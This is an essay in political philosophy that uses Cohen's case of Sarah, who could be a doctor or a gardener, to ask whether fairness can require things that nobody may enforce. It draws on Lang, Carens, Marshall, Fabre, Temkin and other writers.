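It could be unfair of the baker to keep her shop closed even if nobody may make her reopen it. The enforceability premise, that people may enforce whatever fairness requires, rules this out. Cohen in effect rejects the premise in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), where he describes a woman who could work as a doctor or a gardener. He thinks justice requires her to work as a doctor for a gardener's pay, but he doesn't want anyone to make her do it.

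### Doctoring for £20,000

In *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, Lang (2016) calls the woman Sarah. She has three options and would earn £20,000 if pay were equal.

| Option | Sarah's ranking | Everyone else's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor on £50,000 | First | Second |
| Gardener on £20,000 | Second | Third |
| Doctor on £20,000 | Third | First |

Being a doctor wouldn't be a hardship for the doctor in Cohen's example. As Lauer explains in *Unfree and Equal* (2011), Cohen supposes that even on £20,000 she would enjoy her work much more than most people enjoy theirs.

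Cohen uses the example to examine a supposed trilemma, in which we can have any two of equality, efficiency and free choice of occupation, but not all three. An arrangement is inefficient in his sense if some alternative would make everyone better off. Free choice requires "that people not be coerced into particular jobs", in a phrase of Cohen's quoted by Thrasher and Hankins (2013), in *When Justice Demands Inequality*. The trilemma arises because officials seem to have only these policies to choose from:

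- They can fix every salary at £20,000 and let Sarah choose. She gardens, which is inefficient, because everyone including Sarah would rather she were a doctor on £50,000.
- They can let her earn £50,000. She becomes a doctor, but pay is unequal.
- They can order her to be a doctor for £20,000. Pay is equal and no alternative would be better for everyone, but she has lost her free choice.

Cohen answers that Sarah could choose to be a doctor for £20,000. He thinks she would do so in a society with an egalitarian ethos, meaning shared attitudes that lead people to care about equality in their own decisions as well as in their laws. He rejects "both Stalinist force and Rawlsian inducement". The inducement is the higher pay that Rawls would allow talented people if it helped the worst off.

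Thrasher and Hankins object that equality and freedom still favour different options if Sarah has the preferences in the table. They are right if Sarah acts on those preferences, but Cohen claims that she could act on her moral beliefs instead. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, explains the idea with the example of someone who believes in helping old ladies across the road. Such a person doesn't become less free whenever an old lady turns up.

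Acting on one's moral beliefs isn't enough for freedom, though. Lang imagines a kidnapped woman who comes to believe that her kidnappers ought to keep her. However willingly she stays, she isn't free, because they would stop her if she tried to leave. Sarah is free because she can refuse to be a doctor and garden instead. Lang points out that Cohen himself relies on this ability to refuse when he explains why the state shouldn't assign people jobs.

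Lang also argues that a moral rule can restrict people's lives too much even if nobody enforces it. Many of us reject a rule against sex before marriage partly for this reason. A follower of Rawls could similarly hold that the choice of work is too important for a moral rule to restrict. If so, Sarah has no duty to be a doctor. But this argument depends on the value of choosing one's work, and someone who believes that no one may be forced to provide for others need not value that choice so highly.

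### Whether she owes it to anyone

Sarah's willingness to work for equal pay doesn't show that fairness requires it. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, notes that an opponent of equality could agree that Sarah would solve the trilemma by volunteering, and still deny that she has any duty to do so. To refute the enforceability premise, we also need to show that she has this duty.

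Cohen does think she would act badly by refusing. She was lucky to have the talent, she will have a better life than most people whichever job she takes, and others badly need her help. According to Holbo, Cohen adds that she can't excuse herself by saying that gardening fulfils her, because she would give it up for another £30,000. This is a little harsh, since people can love their work and still leave it for enough money. But her willingness to switch does suggest that giving up gardening wouldn't ruin her life.

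It matters exactly what Sarah owes. If fairness required only equal pay, officials could enforce it by capping salaries, just as they could ban the box with Chamberlain's name on it. Nobody would have to supply anything, and Sarah would garden instead. But officials couldn't get her to treat patients without making her provide for others. The provision premise is therefore true of an order to be a doctor, and the inference fails here only if she has a duty that nobody may enforce.

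The philosophers Jonathan Quong and Patrick Tomlin have independently argued against Cohen that equality doesn't require her to be a doctor, because she would earn the same as everyone else by gardening. Their objection holds if we measure equality by income alone, but Cohen also counts how well people's lives go.

Suppose there are only two people, Sarah and a patient whom only she can treat. If she gardens, she has 6 units of whatever equality is measured in, and the patient has 2. If she treats him, they have 4 each. Her advantage when she gardens is the pleasure of gardening, which no tax could transfer to him. Someone can consistently think that fairness requires equality here and that nobody may force her to treat him.

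### Carens's market without unequal pay

The political theorist Joseph Carens had already proposed a similar arrangement for a whole economy. In *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981), he argued that a society could distribute income equally without losing the efficiency of a market, if people worked productively for moral reasons. Employers would still offer different salaries, but the state would tax all income at 100 per cent and share out the proceeds equally.

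Suppose Sarah lives with two gardeners who each earn £20,000 before tax. If she gardens too, the state collects £60,000 and gives everyone £20,000. If she becomes a doctor on £50,000, it collects £90,000 and gives everyone £30,000. That £10,000 gain might persuade her to become a doctor. But in a society of a million workers, her share of the extra £30,000 would be three pence, so she would need a reason other than money.

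The pre-tax salaries in Carens's scheme help with a practical difficulty that Holbo raises. In wartime, when wounded people are dying for lack of doctors, Sarah should clearly give up gardening to work as a doctor. In peacetime, she can't easily tell whether her town needs another doctor more than another gardener. People usually get this information from wages, and if a cap on pay has caused the shortage, Holbo thinks the government should lift the cap instead of waiting for heroes. Under Carens's scheme, Sarah could still learn from a high salary where people needed her, even though she couldn't keep the extra money.

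Holbo finds it far-fetched that people would respond to salaries the same way if they were playing for Monopoly money. *Why not market socialism* (2021) argues further that the scheme couldn't replace a market economy even if moral incentives worked. These are good reasons not to abolish unequal pay now. But as Chris Bertram said in the discussion of Holbo's post, Cohen needs to claim only that people could behave like this, not that they will. The enforceability premise is even easier to test, because we need only one doctor who knows that her patients need her.

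Carens's scheme lets people choose their work but makes them pay the tax. If their wages belong to them before tax, the state is forcing them to provide for one another. For the scheme to satisfy the non-coercion principle no matter who owns the wages, payment would have to be voluntary, and Sarah would pay in her £50,000 because she thought she should.

### Asking too much of the talented

In *Bringing About Equality*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Marshall (2017) defends Cohen's position against two objections. Marshall starts from the claim that people sometimes ought to do something for the sake of equality even though it would be wrong to force them. Anyone who accepts this, and thinks fairness is the reason they ought to do it, has already rejected the enforceability premise.

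Quong presses the objection that the ethos is too demanding. Talented people have to accept equal pay and also choose productive work, which may mean giving up the career they wanted for a small rise in income. Quong doubts that justice, or even morality in general, could require this.

Marshall replies that the sacrifice is usually smaller than it looks, because Cohen counts the burdens of work when he compares how well off people are. Marshall imagines Karl, a bad clerk but a talented farmer, who would rather stay at his desk in the Ministry of Equality. If he stays, Karl and everyone else have 1 unit each. If he farms for higher pay, he has 4 and they have 2. If he farms for equal pay, everyone has 3. These figures allow for his dislike of farming, so he does better by farming for equal pay than by staying at his desk.

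Marshall also describes three campers who each insist on the chore they like best and do it badly. Vladimir fishes, Leon builds the fires and Mikhail hunts rabbits. They would all have a better trip if Vladimir hunted, Leon fished and Mikhail built the fires.

This is a good reply for the campers, but it doesn't help much with Sarah, who would rather garden for £20,000 than be a doctor for the same money. Marshall concedes that what people prefer can differ from what makes them better off by Cohen's measure. In the two-person version of the case, Sarah plainly loses by treating the patient.

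Cohen can say instead that her sacrifice is reasonable. He allows everyone a personal prerogative to pursue their own interests to some extent, and writes that "we are not nothing but slaves to social justice". If being a doctor would make Sarah miserable, he would count her misery as a burden and wouldn't expect her to do it. But it is hard to say how far the prerogative extends. If it covers a strong preference for gardening, Sarah has no duty to work as a doctor, and if it doesn't, she may reasonably question its purpose.

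Thrasher and Hankins use the prerogative against Cohen. They argue that anyone who really cares about individual freedom must accept that it sometimes conflicts with equality and welfare, and that justice then permits some inequality. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that fairness never requires equal shares.

### Why not draft her?

Marshall's other objection concerns consistency. Cohen thinks the state may tax people against their will to promote equality, so Marshall asks why it may not also order Sarah to be a doctor.

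Lang sets out Cohen's reasons against drafting people into jobs. People would hide their talents to avoid the draft, and officials would know too little to assign jobs well. People would find it harder to act from a sense of justice if they also had to avoid punishment. Officials would also have to manipulate people, using private knowledge of what pleases and bores them.

None of these is fully convincing. Lang observes that Cohen usually imagines conscientious citizens, who wouldn't hide their talents, and that Sarah could obey an order to be a doctor because she agreed with it. Marshall reports Otsuka's objection that ordering people into jobs would still be wrong if everyone's talents and tastes were already common knowledge, so prying can't be the main problem.

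Fabre thinks that Cohen's opposition to forced labour favours the better-off. Cohen lets officials tax people based on rough estimates of how much the tax will hurt each of them, and Fabre sees no reason why officials couldn't also estimate roughly how burdensome a job would be. Drafting doctors would sometimes be unfair to a reluctant one, but if officials never drafted anyone, some patients would go without treatment, and Fabre argues that the patients have more to lose. In an earlier book, Fabre had accepted that justice requires conscripting people into some kinds of work.

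Marshall answers that being made to do a job is usually much worse than being made to pay a tax. He imagines Bartleby, a talented copyist of legal documents. If Bartleby copies them because he thinks he owes society some useful work, his life may go well. If he doesn't believe this and the state forces him, he spends his working days on something he would prefer not to do. A tax would let him decide how to spend those days. Marshall concludes that forced labour would typically make people equal by making their lives worse, when they could have been equal and better off without it.

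This seems right about most jobs, though Marshall admits there may be exceptions. Being forced to work as a doctor for an afternoon could burden Sarah less than a lifetime of heavy taxes. Marshall also suggests that Cohen could deny that people have a moral duty to take particular jobs, even if the distribution would be more just if people took them. That would neatly avoid drafting Sarah, but it would also remove the duty that made her a counterexample.

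The objection is serious for Cohen, because he supports redistributive taxes and rejects self-ownership, which Otsuka thinks is the main reason not to force people to work. It is much less serious for someone who accepts the non-coercion principle. They can refuse to force Sarah to work as a doctor for the same reason they refuse to tax earnings they consider hers, and still think it unfair of her to garden instead. So a libertarian with egalitarian views about fairness may be better placed than Cohen to use Sarah's case against the inference.

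### Fairness or benevolence

Vallentyne says that people usually understand justice as concerning only duties that others may force us to perform. On this usage, if nobody may force Sarah to treat patients, justice doesn't require her to, and we might call her duty one of benevolence instead. The enforceability premise would then be true by definition, and a defender of the inference would need to establish only the provision premise.

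There is a good case for using the word this way. Force is a serious matter, and people who say that justice requires something are usually asking for a law. It also seems odd to say that patients have a real claim to Sarah's care if no one may do anything when she ignores it. A court will enforce a debt of £20, so if she owes a dying man treatment, it seems that she should not be free to refuse because she would rather prune roses. A libertarian can add that the answer makes no difference to politics, because even if Sarah persuaded every doctor in the country to be as egalitarian as she is, no one would have a reason to change the law.

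A defender of the inference who settles for this still has a substantial conclusion, but gives up the claim that having more than others is never unfair, unless "fair" also covers only what people may enforce. The earlier case of a parent's presents suggests that it covers more. Suppose a father pays for one daughter's piano lessons, holidays and driving lessons, and gives her sister only what she needs. The sister can fairly complain, though nobody may make him divide his spending equally.

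The neglected daughter's complaint is about how her father treats her compared with her sister, which is what we normally mean by unfairness. It would be strange to say that he merely lacks benevolence, since he may be more generous to her than most fathers are to their children. He could also end the unfairness by cancelling the piano lessons, which would hardly make him more benevolent.

Many of us would think it none of an official's business to correct the father, even if the official knew everything about the household and could correct him without doing any harm. This suggests that the harm done by policing families isn't the only reason officials should stay out. A defender could say, correctly, that parents have special duties because they chose to have children. But that explains why the father owes his daughters equal treatment, not why nobody may enforce it.

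Strangers can treat one another unfairly in this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* points out that even if firms hired without prejudice, women and Black workers would lack equal opportunity if customers refused to buy what those workers made. Legislators might reasonably leave such customers alone. Marshall also allows that a society with perfectly just laws against discrimination could contain unjust discrimination where the state may not interfere.

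These examples show that fairness can require things that nobody may enforce, but they don't show that it requires Sarah to be a doctor. One could reasonably hold that the customers wrong the workers by insulting them, while Sarah insults nobody by gardening. But this position depends on a view about what makes inequality unfair, and someone can accept the non-coercion principle while rejecting that view.

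### An eagle that only one hiker sees

Some philosophers think that inequality can be unfair even when nobody has a duty to do anything about it. Hausman (2014) discusses this idea using the example of two people enjoying a day's hike. The happier of the two is lucky enough to see an eagle. On the view that equality is good in itself, it would have been better if the other hiker had seen it, even if total happiness had been the same.

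Nobody wronged the less happy hiker, and nobody could have made the eagle fly past again. Larry Temkin, a leading defender of this kind of egalitarianism, would still call the outcome bad in one respect, because it is "comparatively unfair" that one person is worse off than another through no fault of their own. Hausman objects that if "comparatively unfair" only means "unequal", Temkin hasn't told us what is bad about inequality.

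Temkin could answer that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that unfairness is as good a place to stop as suffering. People who feel nothing for the unlucky hiker probably won't find this persuasive. But they can't use the non-coercion principle to refute him, since the claim that an outcome is bad doesn't imply that anyone may use force to prevent it.

Temkin's view is a weaker counterexample than Sarah's case. It implies that unequal shares can be unfair, but if requiring something means giving someone a duty, fairness doesn't *require* anything of the hikers. His view matters more to people who infer from the principle that there is nothing regrettable about inequality. Even if they are right that nobody may tax or draft Sarah, it could still be a pity that some people are healthy and others are not.

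### Letting her garden

Equality is purely voluntary only if Sarah is free to refuse. As in the society of willing workers that Cohen described in 1986, it isn't enough that nobody ever has to use force. If the law would draft her whenever she stopped volunteering, her society would breach the non-coercion principle, so her neighbours must be prepared to go without a doctor.

They must also leave her a real alternative. If Sarah could garden only by going hungry, she would be like the person in Otsuka's example who has to work for the owner of all the world's resources, and calling her a volunteer would be misleading. Subtler pressure is harder to judge. Lauer suggests that a state might exploit people's predictable biases to steer them into useful work, which would limit their freedom without ordering them to do anything. Fabre mentions the philosopher Nir Eyal's worry that teaching everyone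 to be so altruistic would probably require a lot of intrusion. Neither method forces Sarah to treat patients, but a society that relied heavily on either would be less free than one that only tried to persuade her with arguments.

Cohen concluded that without force, nobody can guarantee equality. If the next generation of doctors cares less about equality and holds out for £50,000, everyone else can either pay them or do without doctors. It doesn't follow that the new doctors are treating anyone fairly. Their patients may tell them they are being unfair, and may think less of them, but must let them garden instead if they choose.
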